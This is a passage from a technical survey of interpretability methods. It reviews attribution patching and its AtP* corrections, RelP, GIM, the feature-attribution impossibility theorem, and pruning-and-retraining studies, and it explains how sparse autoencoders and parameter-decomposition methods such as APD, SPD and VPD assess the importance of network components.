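In the example, the estimate now uses the true change of −0.88. For keys, the calculation replaces one key at a time and adds up the effects on all the queries that use it. The naive method takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, but Kramár and colleagues found one that takes time proportional to the square. The two corrections together take less computation than two forward passes.

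A component can affect the output directly, and also indirectly by changing what later layers do. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the derivative gives the correct direct effect but overstates the indirect effect by 5%, as −0.9975, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small.

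The repair, GradDrop, blocks the indirect routes one layer at a time:

1. Choose a layer and set the derivative passing back through its output to zero.
2. Finish the backward pass and compute the estimates for all components.
3. Repeat this for each of the model's L layers.
4. For each component, add up the absolute values of its L estimates and divide by L − 1.

GradDrop divides by L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the component above is in a model with ten layers and its indirect effect runs entirely through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking its own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other eight gives 0.0025. The final score is 1.02/9, or 0.113. This is more than twice the true effect, so GradDrop does not correct the size of the estimate, but it moves the component far enough up the ranking for someone to test it.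 GradDrop needs L backward passes, or about half as many if it reuses intermediate results.

Kramár and colleagues tested both repairs, together called AtP\*, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer than any of the alternatives, such as patching components in random order or in blocks, and the repairs reduced the number further. The paper shows this gain in graphs but gives no overall percentage. On the city prompt, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the softmax.

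GradDrop helped with a few badly misranked neurons. For two of the three worst, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits with direct and indirect effects cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between two indirect routes. When Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, GradDrop helped less, because the cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons scored over many prompts.

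They evaluated only the ranking and say they present no evidence on whether the estimated sizes match the true ones. Patching a component is therefore the safer way to measure how much it contributes.

### Searching for missed components in groups

At this scale, a random sample of single components is a weak check. If ten important components remain among a million low-scoring ones, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

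Kramár and colleagues instead patch random groups of components. They put each component into a group with a fixed probability, then measure the effect of patching the whole group. After many groups, they compare the average effect of the groups that contain a given component with the average of those that don't. The difference estimates that component's own effect, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on its size. The largest limit among the components outside the top 1,024, for example, supports a statement of the form "with 99% confidence, no missed component has an effect larger than this".

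Patching components in groups of thousands takes far fewer passes than patching them individually. But this method assumes that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. If two components can substitute for each other, the effect appears only in groups that contain both. Small groups rarely contain both, so the test may miss the pair.

### Changing the derivative instead

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula of attribution patching but replace the derivative with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, which alters the rules of the backward pass. It takes no more passes than attribution patching does. The main changes for language models are:

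- Layer normalisation divides activations by a measure of their spread. The backward pass treats this divisor as a constant.
- It treats attention weights as constants.
- Many language models use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that multiplies the input z by a factor between 0 and 1. The backward pass treats the factor as a constant.
- Where the model multiplies two signals that depend on the same input, it halves the derivative.

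The rule for GELU matters most where the curve is flat. At z = −0.75, the slope is almost zero, so ordinary back-propagation passes back almost no gradient, while the rule's constant factor is 0.23. Multiplying this factor by z gives the exact change in GELU's output when z changes to zero, but only an approximation when z changes to another value.

Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". For the outputs of the neuron layers in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a linear correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also did better on the other seven models, though its advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

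Jafari and colleagues got the figure of 0.006 by scoring the output of a whole layer at each position. Changing that whole output can easily go beyond the range where the slope is accurate, so the figure does not show that attribution patching fails on individual neurons. When Kramár and colleagues scored single neurons, attribution patching ranked most of them well.

RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so queries and keys get a score of zero whatever they do. These are the components where Kramár and colleagues made their largest improvement. Jafari and colleagues did not test queries and keys, and they say that attention needs a more careful choice of rules. Li and Subramani nevertheless used RelP to select circuits in 2026. They took the derivative on the corrupted prompt, so their scores estimate what restoring a component would repair.

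### When exact removal understates a component too

All the comparisons so far treat the effect of removing one component as the right answer. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common case in which that effect is misleading. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If the first attention score is suppressed, the softmax moves all the weight to the second position, and the output is still 1. Suppressing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Suppressing both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

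The derivative fails in the same way. Let sₖ be the attention weight on position k, and gₖ the derivative of the output logit z with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the attention score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

If all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally, every difference gⱼ − gₖ among them is zero. The remaining positions have tiny weights, so the sum is close to zero. A score can therefore pass a spot check and still miss both positions, because the removal effect it is checked against is wrong too.

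Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They searched for it among the most influential 1% of attention weights and found it in every input, an average of 65 to 1,200 times each, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

GIM changes the backward pass to estimate the joint effect. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. Positions with different contributions then count for more, and the derivative no longer vanishes. Like RelP, GIM treats the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, because removing one component would otherwise make the remaining ones larger.

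It also halves the derivative at multiplications. Edin and colleagues give an example in which X = 3 is multiplied by 4 to give a query and by 5 to give a key. The product of the query and key is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180. The derivative with respect to X is 120, which puts the change at 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true value. Halving the derivative corrects this because both factors are proportional to X. A real component may affect the query much more than the key, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is then too crude.

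In their tests, the altered softmax predicted the joint effect better than the ordinary derivative, and GIM also did well on a benchmark of circuit-finding methods. But they chose the temperature by trial and assumed that a disturbance always affects all the interacting attention scores. When a disturbance affects only one score, removing a single component is the right comparison. Spot checks should therefore remove groups of components for GIM and single components for plain attribution patching.

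### An impossibility theorem and what it covers

Empirical checks leave open whether a better formula could make them unnecessary. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large family of formulas, it can't. Their theorem is about input features, and it covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness, introduced earlier with integrated gradients: the attributions always add up to the model's output on the example minus its average output on the baseline.
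- Linearity: whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution is the same as for its own function alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value. The user wants to know how the output changes as one feature moves by up to δ from its actual value, with the other features fixed. There are two candidate behaviours, for example "the output rises" and "the output falls", each specified as an exact curve. The theorem makes two assumptions:

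1. The feature can take any value in an interval that extends beyond δ on both sides, and the baseline has some probability of falling in that interval but more than δ away from the actual value.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. For either curve, it must include every model that follows the curve within δ, regardless of the other features, and continues outside as any function made of two linear pieces. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this if the curves themselves consist of linear pieces.

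Now take any rule that chooses between the two behaviours from the attributions alone. Let p₀ be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the rule identifies it correctly, and p₁ the same for the second. Then

p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1.

A coin toss gets exactly 1, so in the worst case no such rule beats guessing.

A case with a single feature shows why. Let the feature x be 1, the baseline 0 and δ 0.1. One model outputs x. The other model's output rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method attributes 1 to the feature in both. But increasing x from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The proof constructs such pairs for any two behaviours.

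The theorem doesn't cover the plain derivative, which isn't complete because it ignores the baseline. In the example, the derivative is +1 for one model and −1 for the other. Multiplying it by the activation doesn't make it complete. In the saturated example used earlier to compare the formulas, the two units' derivative scores add up to 0, even though removing both units raises the loss by 1.

A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still fail. Bilodeau and colleagues also state that the derivative can perfectly separate models that change little from models that change more, if δ is small enough. But their proposition uses one δ for the whole class of models, which can't work for a rich class because, whatever δ is, some model is flat at the example and rises steeply within δ of it. The result holds for a single model, or for a class with a limit on how quickly slopes can change.

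The theorem also does not rule out predicting a removal effect. Removal moves a unit to its baseline value. If δ is large enough to include that value and the baseline is a single point, the first assumption fails, so the theorem does not apply. Integrated gradients can still get the removal effect wrong for another reason, when units interact.

To test whether the worst-case result matters for networks that people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were about as accurate as guessing in almost all cases. The plain derivative did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images. *The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* proves a separate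 limit for rankings of strongly correlated features.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. One of their examples tests whether a 5% change in any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, moves the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the features do, a test with about 20,000 runs detects such a dependence over 90% of the time and produces no false positives.

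## Removing low-scoring units and retraining

Even a derivative score that agrees perfectly with exact removal predicts only the loss immediately after the removal. Engineers usually then retrain the network, and the remaining units change to compensate for the missing one. This often produces a good small network, but it is less clear what we can learn from it about the large one. The same problem arises in Mozer and Smolensky's most impressive example of finding a rule.

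### The train problem

The task is to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones using seven features, such as whether a train has a long car. Two short rules both sort the training examples correctly:

- A train is eastbound if it has a long car and a triangular load.
- A train is eastbound if it has an open car or white wheels.

Each rule needs only two features. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with seven inputs, one hidden unit and one output, then removed inputs until two remained. In all 100 runs, the remaining two were the pair that one of the rules needs. Only two of the 21 possible pairs meet this condition, so random removal would succeed 9.5% of the time. Other removal procedures they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

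The untrimmed network, however, used nearly all its inputs, because six of the seven features are partly correlated with the direction of travel. A new train with a long car and a triangular load, but no open car and no white wheels, would be eastbound by the first rule and westbound by the second. We can't predict the untrimmed network's output from either rule, because it also uses other features. Painting the train's wheels white could well affect that output, though it cannot affect the output of a network trimmed to the first rule.

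The trimmed network therefore gives a short rule that describes the task and the trimmed network itself, but doesn't explain the original network. Different runs can also produce different rules of the two, though Mozer and Smolensky don't report how often each appeared. Two runs could end with different rules even if their original networks used much the same mixture of inputs.

In some cases the small network is a part of the large one and performs the task with the original weights. Mozer and Smolensky were surprised that removing a hidden unit often left performance above their criterion with no further training. They report this as a general observation about hidden units and give no figures for the train problem before retraining.

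### Trimming hidden units

In two other experiments, Mozer and Smolensky tested whether trimming hidden units improved learning. The first task was a multiplexor, in which two control inputs determine which of four other inputs the output should copy. Networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn it in 17 of 100 runs, while networks trimmed from eight units to four never failed. The trimmed networks also needed slightly less training in total, with a median of 45 passes through the data instead of 52.

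The second task was to memorise 20 random pairs of inputs and outputs. Over ten sets of pairs, networks that started with two hidden units failed in 17% of runs, compared with 8.3% for networks trimmed from six units to two. Trimming lowered the failure rate on nine sets but raised it from 38% to 55% on the other.

These results are evidence that spare units make learning easier and can often be removed afterwards, but they don't indicate that trimming gives better explanations. The random pairs, in particular, have no underlying rule for a trimmed network to reveal.

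### Why retraining weakens the link

Retraining can make a correct score irrelevant to the final result. Suppose two units always have the same activation h, which is either 1 or −1, and the output should equal h. Their outgoing weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is exactly right. With a squared error, removing the first unit raises the loss by 0.81, and removing the second raises it by 0.01. After either removal, retraining can move the remaining weight to 1 and bring the loss back to zero.

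The removal effects differ by a factor of 81, yet the two retrained networks perform equally well. If an engineer removes the first unit and retrains the network, the second unit performs the whole computation, although it performed only a tenth of it in the original network. Studying the retrained network would therefore give a badly wrong idea of the second unit's original role.

Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested how much this matters in practice. Oracle pruning means removing the parts whose loss raises the training loss least, a choice that derivative scores are meant to approximate. Feng and colleagues removed many selections of parts from a trained network and recorded the training loss for each. They then retrained each pruned network and measured its accuracy on new examples. The study covered about 37,000 trained models.

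Feng and colleagues compared loss before retraining with accuracy afterwards using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs of pruned networks that fall in the same order on both measurements minus the share that fall in opposite order. If low loss predicts high accuracy, the correlation should be clearly negative. They required it to be below −0.2 and statistically significant.

In a very small digit-reading network, all 252 ways of removing half of the ten filters in a layer could be tested. For the first layer, the correlation was −0.51, so the loss was a useful guide. The correlation was stronger (−0.60) when only two filters were removed, but had the wrong sign (+0.24) when eight were removed. Removing half of the filters in all three layers gave a correlation of only −0.14. The correlation also weakened on harder images and in deeper or wider versions of the network.

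For larger image networks, they sampled random selections that removed half of the filters in most layers. The last column of the table gives the share of selections that were more accurate after retraining than the selection with the lowest loss before retraining.

| Network and images | Correlation of loss before retraining with accuracy after | Selections that beat the lowest-loss one |
|---|---|---|
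| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 25.3% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 71.2% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.19 | 36.9% |

The correlation was also positive (0.16) for ten pruned versions of a vision transformer, an image network built from attention heads. But ten is a small sample, and these networks barely worked before retraining. Their training losses were between 6.98 and 7.07, worse than the 6.91 they would get by giving all 1,000 ImageNet classes equal probability. Feng and colleagues then retrained them for 300 passes through the data, so it isn't surprising that the small differences in loss beforehand didn't predict how well the networks did afterwards.

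Four pruned versions of a 3.1-billion-parameter vision-language model ranked in nearly the reverse of the expected order, though their final scores differed by less than half a point.

### Derivative scores and random choices

Feng and colleagues also tested the first-order Taylor score of Molchanov and colleagues on ResNet50 with CIFAR-100. They removed random selections of filters and measured the correlation between the score of the removed filters and the final accuracy, which should be negative if the score is useful. The correlation was 0.046 for the Taylor score and −0.006 for weight size. Neither differs significantly from zero (p = 0.39 and 0.91), so the experiment gives no reason to prefer weight size, although Feng and colleagues conclude that weight size behaves as expected and the Taylor score doesn't.

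Mozer and Smolensky removed units gradually, which might preserve the link between the loss after removal and the result after retraining better than removing half of the filters at once. Feng and colleagues tested this by pruning ResNet50 in five rounds, removing 10% of the parameters each time and retraining between rounds. The training loss after each removal still didn't predict the final result. The only significant correlation was −0.12 with the final test loss, meaning that a lower loss after removal was weakly associated with a higher final test loss.

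A weak correlation among random selections doesn't rule out an advantage to removing the lowest-scoring half of a network's filters. A random half contains a mixture of important and unimportant filters, so a thousand random halves almost certainly don't include the half with the lowest scores. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) compares established criteria with random choice more directly. With up to half of the filters removed, randomly pruned image networks did about as well after fine-tuning (further training of the pruned network) as networks pruned by the best methods of the time. The paper attributes the recovery to the networks' plasticity, or ability to adapt to damage, and not to the criteria.

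Language models can recover in a similar way. Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, removed two of every four neighbouring weights, then adjusted the rest one block of layers at a time to reproduce the original model's activations. They chose which weights to remove by size alone, by Wanda, which multiplies weight size by the size of the incoming activations, or by SparseGPT, which uses second-order information. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy before the adjustment was 41.2% with weight size, 59.2% with Wanda and 60.8% with SparseGPT. Afterwards it was 61.5% with the first two and 61.6% with SparseGPT. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, weight size still trailed the other two by almost four points after the adjustment. Wagner and colleagues didn't test first-order derivative scores, but their results show that one criterion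 can look much better than another mainly because the remaining weights haven't been adjusted.

These results don't show that derivative scores are wrong about the original network. Feng and colleagues note that choosing what to remove by estimated loss beats choosing by weight size when no retraining follows. But an engineer who wants to predict performance after full retraining should measure it after partial retraining. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, accuracy after a tenth of the retraining correlated closely with final accuracy.

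### What retraining changes inside the network

The retrained network may rely on different units than the original, even when its accuracy is the same. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) separated the effects of pruning and retraining by using an unpruned copy of the original vision transformer as a control and giving it the same further training.

For each class of image, Zhang used derivative scores to select 50 neurons in the last block, then measured how well their activations separated that class from others, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The average was 0.853 in the original network, 0.791 in a network retrained after losing 70% of its weights, and 0.773 in a control trained further without pruning. Further training alone therefore accounts for the drop, and the pruned network scored slightly higher than the control.

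Zhang also looked for the smallest set of components that could reproduce the network's decisions about a class. These sets contained 15.0% of all components on average in the original network and 15.8% in the pruned and retrained one. The sets in the pruned network had about a third as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. A person would still have about as many components to interpret. Zhang pruned individual weights with Wanda and by weight size, so the result doesn't directly cover the removal of whole units. It does show that pruning doesn't automatically produce short rules like those from the train problem.

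One result seems to be evidence that scores stay stable during retraining. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) cut a model of atomic systems from 256 channels to 128 using scores based on gradients and activations. The remaining channels' scores before and after retraining had a rank correlation of 0.81, and 14 of the top 16 channels stayed in the top 16. The paper presents this as support for choosing all the channels at once. However, the first scores were computed after pruning, so the comparison misses any change caused by the removal itself. A channel can also keep its rank while changing what it computes.

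Even without retraining, surviving pruning is weak evidence of importance. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on three language models before and after pruning. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked for features that matched before and after pruning. Removing the features with the best matches affected the output no more than removing those with the worst.

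Borobia and colleagues found matches for 50% to 80% of features between the original and lightly pruned models, but these matches are hard to interpret. The researchers appear to have used the same random starting values for the autoencoders in these comparisons, which could account for much of the agreement. By the same test, two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different random starting values shared fewer than 4% of their features.

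### Pruning while training continues

When pruning happens during ordinary training, there may be no finished original network to explain. *DADP* (2026) describes a method that permanently removes any connection whose score falls below a threshold. If a unit loses all its outgoing connections, it no longer receives any gradient, so its incoming connections score zero at the next pruning step and the method removes them too. Those zeros result from the earlier cuts and don't show that the unit was useless before them. Other methods, which *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) groups under dynamic sparse training, also regrow connections during training, so the final set of connections may never have worked together in the early network.

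Some recent pruning methods do not retrain the network while choosing which units to remove. *Structured Neuron Pruning in Deep Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) tests neurons with temporary masks that set their activations to zero, and deletes none until the search ends, so resetting the mask restores the original network exactly. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) removes a few units at a time and recomputes the scores after each round, but leaves the remaining weights unchanged throughout. *Unlearning Noise in PINNs* (2026) also recomputes its scores as it prunes, and fine-tunes only after the last removal.

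These methods use other scores, but the same sequence of steps suits derivative scores. Before fine-tuning, the trimmed network's weights are all unchanged from the original network. If it still performs the task, the remaining units were sufficient for that task in the original network, at least when the removed units are held at zero.

### Records to keep

Anyone who trims a network and may later want to make a claim about the original should save:

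- **The checkpoint:** a copy of all the weights from just before the first removal, and another after each round.
- **The scores:** the values for every unit, including those removed, with the loss, examples and baseline value used to compute them.
- **The performance before retraining:** the loss and the individual answers immediately after each removal.
- **A retrained control:** a copy of the original network that received the same further training with nothing removed.

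With the original weights, researchers can selectively undo a removal. Zhang removed 70% of a vision transformer's weights without retraining, which cut its accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only those that belonged to the original network's set of components for alligators brought accuracy back to 92%.

The same records would show what the train network was doing. An experimenter could take the checkpoint from before trimming, hold the five discarded inputs at zero and run the network on all the trains. If it still classified them correctly, the two remaining features would have been sufficient in the original network. If it needed retraining to do so, the rule would describe only the trimmed network.

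## Selecting components for each input while training an explanation

Retraining a pruned network changes the network that a researcher may want to explain. The researcher can instead freeze the target network and train a second model to describe it. The second model has many parts but uses only a few on each input, so training needs a rule for choosing them. Some methods choose parts by a score based on a derivative. Training then adjusts mainly the chosen parts, so an error in the score can change both what the second model learns and which of its parts look important.

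### Sparse autoencoders with and without derivatives

In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder turns a layer's activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, called latents. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, and the decoder reconstructs x by multiplying each direction by its latent and adding the results. Training minimises the squared distance between x and the reconstruction. The top-k version keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) describes this design and points out that earlier ways of encouraging sparsity didn't guarantee a sparse description of every input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applies the design to language models, and one of its autoencoders has 16 million latents for a single layer of GPT-4.

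Ordinary top-k selection chooses latents by size, without using derivatives. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found that size is a poor guide to influence on the loss. When they added random vectors to GPT-2's activations, the length of the vector correlated only weakly with the change in loss, and the effect could vary a thousandfold depending on the vector's direction. The first-order estimate, which multiplies the vector by the derivative of the loss, generally predicted the change better, especially in later layers and for small vectors.

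Their gradient sparse autoencoder therefore keeps the k latents with the highest values of

zᵢ + β · zᵢ · |dᵢ · ∇L|.

Here zᵢ is the latent's value before selection, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and ∇L is the derivative of the language model's loss with respect to the layer's activations. Dropping latent i moves the reconstruction by −zᵢdᵢ, which changes the loss by about −zᵢ(dᵢ · ∇L). The second term is therefore a constant β times the latent's absolute derivative score, with a baseline of zero. The derivative affects only which latents are kept, not their values, and training still minimises the reconstruction error.

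For example, suppose one latent has a value of 3 and a derivative of 0.00001 along its direction, and another has a value of 1 and a derivative of 0.00008. Ordinary selection would pick the first. With β at 100,000, the setting that Olmo and colleagues used, the first scores 3 + (3 × 1) = 6 and the second scores 1 + (1 × 8) = 9, so the second is selected instead. The derivatives they measured along decoder directions averaged between 0.00002 and 0.00003, so the derivative term was typically two to three times as large as the latent's value.

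On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the new rule gave about the same reconstruction error as an ordinary top-k autoencoder. When Olmo and colleagues ran the rest of the language model on the reconstructed activations, its loss rose slightly less with the new rule, mostly in the settings with more active latents. Setting β too high made both measures worse. Three human raters, who didn't know which method had produced each latent, judged whether each one responded to a single concept. They rated the two kinds of autoencoder about equally interpretable.

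The largest difference was in steering, where an experimenter adds a latent's direction to the activations and observes the output. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues identified the words its direction promotes most. On average, steering with latents from the gradient version raised the probability of those words over five times as much as steering with latents from the other autoencoder, and it affected other words less. The strongest latents were about equally strong in both autoencoders, but the gradient version had fewer latents with hardly any effect.

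This is good evidence that the latents can influence the output, but weaker evidence that the model itself uses them, since steering can push activations to values they don't normally reach. The selection of latents also depends partly on the correct answer, because the loss is computed using the word that actually comes next, which the model hasn't yet predicted. If the same text continues in two different ways, the autoencoder may select different latents at the point just before the continuations differ, even though the layer's activations there are identical.

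### Dividing up the weights

Activations are the results of a network's computation, and one might prefer to take apart the weights that perform it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) for this purpose. APD represents the target's weights as a sum of components. Each component contains one number for every weight in the network, so it can spread over many neurons and several layers. A single training step goes as follows:

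1. Run an input through the frozen target network and record the outputs.
2. Use back-propagation to calculate the derivative of every output with respect to every weight.
3. Combine these derivatives with each component to give the component a score.
4. Add up the k highest-scoring components, use the sum as a new set of weights, and run the same input again.
5. Adjust the components to reduce three losses, described below.

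If fₒ is one of the network's d outputs, θᵢ one of its weights and Pᵢ the matching number in a component, the component's score is

A = √( (1/d) · Σₒ (Σᵢ Pᵢ · ∂fₒ/∂θᵢ)² ).

The inner sum is a derivative with respect to a gate, as in Mozer and Smolensky's score, but here the gate multiplies a component of the weights instead of a unit. The size of the derivative estimates how much output o would change if the component were subtracted from the network. Taking the root mean square over all outputs combines these estimates into one positive number.

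APD differentiates the outputs rather than the loss, so its scores don't vanish when the target network has finished training. An output can still depend strongly on weights that are already at their best values. This method requires one backward pass for each output, which is practical for a toy network with 100 outputs, but a language model may have 50,000, one for each word or piece of a word. Braun and colleagues suggest that random sampling might reduce this to a single pass.

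The three losses have different jobs:

- **Faithfulness** is the squared difference between the target's weights and the sum of all the components.
- **Minimality** measures how far the outputs of the second run, with only k components, are from the target's outputs.
- **Simplicity** penalises active components that use more layers, or more directions within a layer, than they need. The ideal penalty would count each weight matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it uses. Since a count has no useful derivative, APD penalises the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength along each direction.

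A network with two weights and output 2a + 3b shows how the first two losses work together. Suppose only one of the inputs a and b is active at a time. The components (2, 0) and (0, 3) add up to the weights. When a = 1 and b = 0, they score 2 and 0, and the first alone gives the correct output of 2. Two copies of (1, 1.5) also add up to the weights, but either copy alone gives an output of 1, so the minimality loss rules them out.

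"Faithfulness" here means only that the components sum to the original weights. As Braun and colleagues point out, this is stricter than the usual sense of reproducing behaviour, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. But it sets no requirement for any individual component. In their counterexample, all but one of the components are specialised networks that perform the target's tasks by unrelated methods, and the last component equals the target's weights minus all the others. The components sum exactly to the target's weights, and one of them is enough for each task, but they reveal nothing about how the target works.

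To exclude such cases, they also require that an experimenter be able to remove the inactive components, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. The invented specialists fail this test because the last component cancels the others only when all of them are present. Testing every combination would take far too much computation, so APD relies on the derivative scores to indicate which components are inactive.

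### Three networks with known mechanisms, and the settings they needed

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the right answer. The first network compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recovers it. Since few features are active at once, the network can store more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature has its own column of weights, so each column should become a component. APD found almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 for five features in two dimensions and 0.996 for 40 features in ten. However, the components were only about 89% and 94% of the correct length.

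The second network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. APD mostly found one component per function. Braun and colleagues checked this by removing half of the components at random. The output usually changed little when they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when the removed components included them. Some components also partly computed a second function. The third network spreads the same task over two layers of 25 neurons. APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them combined two functions.

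The table shows how much the settings varied. The last row is for an additional network that Braun and colleagues built by hand to compute four curves, each switched on by its own input.

| Target network | Features active per input, on average | Components kept per input, on average | Weight on minimality | Weight on simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.7 |
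| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 hand-built functions | 0.2 | 0.222 | 5 | 5 |

The number of components kept per input is an average because APD selects the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs. This number needed careful adjustment. In the network with 100 functions, keeping 1.28 components per input spread some functions over several components, while keeping 1 produced more components that handled two functions. On a toy network, one can choose the number by looking at how many features are active, but nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model.

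For the smallest network, Braun and colleagues also had to compute the derivatives on the sum of the components instead of the target network, a change that didn't help elsewhere. Their result for the hand-built network was cherry-picked from many runs, and small changes in the settings led to very different outcomes. They report that the larger toy networks were less sensitive to the settings, and suspect that interference between features makes tiny networks unusually difficult.

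### Replacing the derivative score with random removal

Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dropped both the derivative score and top-k selection. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures the incoming activations along one direction and writes the result along another. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can still represent superposition.

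For each subcomponent, SPD trains a tiny network that takes that measurement as its input and outputs a number g between 0 and 1. This is the subcomponent's predicted causal importance on the current input. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent entirely without affecting the output. If g is 0.95, it should be possible to shrink it by up to 5%. SPD tests the prediction by drawing a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiplying the subcomponent by

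m = g + (1 − g) · r.

SPD does this for all subcomponents at once, runs the network, and penalises any difference from the target's output. If the prediction for an important subcomponent is too low, random removal will eventually damage the output, and training will raise the prediction. A second penalty, on g, stops SPD from treating every subcomponent as important. A third loss, the same as in APD, makes the subcomponents add up to the target's weights.

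SPD still trains with derivatives from back-propagation but no longer uses them to measure importance. It also computes them on networks in which many subcomponents are already partly removed. A large effect can therefore show up during training even when the intact network's derivatives don't show it, as happens under saturation.

On the superposition networks, the lengths of SPD's subcomponents came within about 1% of the correct values. SPD also succeeded on two harder networks. The first was the superposition network with an extra layer that passes its input on unchanged. In the version with five features and two dimensions, SPD found five subcomponents for the features and two for the extra layer, while APD failed to find the right decomposition. The second network spread 102 functions over three layers, where Bushnaq and colleagues found APD too sensitive to its settings. SPD's results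 on the two- and three-layer networks still depended on the random starting values.

SPD also contradicted part of APD's earlier success. In the network with 100 functions, APD had split the neurons' outgoing weights into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD found that these weights form a single block of rank 50 that is used on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k. They say they had been unsure of the right answer for these weights, and they prefer SPD's partly because it reproduces the network more cleanly and fits theoretical work they had not yet published. That is reasonable evidence, but it means the "known mechanism" for this half of the network came partly from SPD, the method being tested.

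SPD is also sensitive to one setting, the weight on the importance penalty. If the weight is too low, many subcomponents count as important for a single function. If it is too high, SPD splits the outgoing weights into roughly one piece per function, much as APD did. Bushnaq and colleagues say that SPD is far less sensitive to this weight than APD is to k, but they could recognise a good value by comparing the result with the one they expected.

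### A small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a complete language model using VPD, a successor to SPD. They had trained the model themselves, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Earlier work had applied SPD to only a single layer of GPT-2 small. VPD adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, and a harsher test of the importance predictions. Besides removing subcomponents at random, it uses gradient ascent to search for the permitted combination of removals that damages the output most. This is a new use of derivatives, to find counterexamples to the explanation.

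VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of these counted as important at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicted new text under different treatments. The last column gives the fraction of its original training that the target model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
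|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random partial removal of the unimportant ones | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

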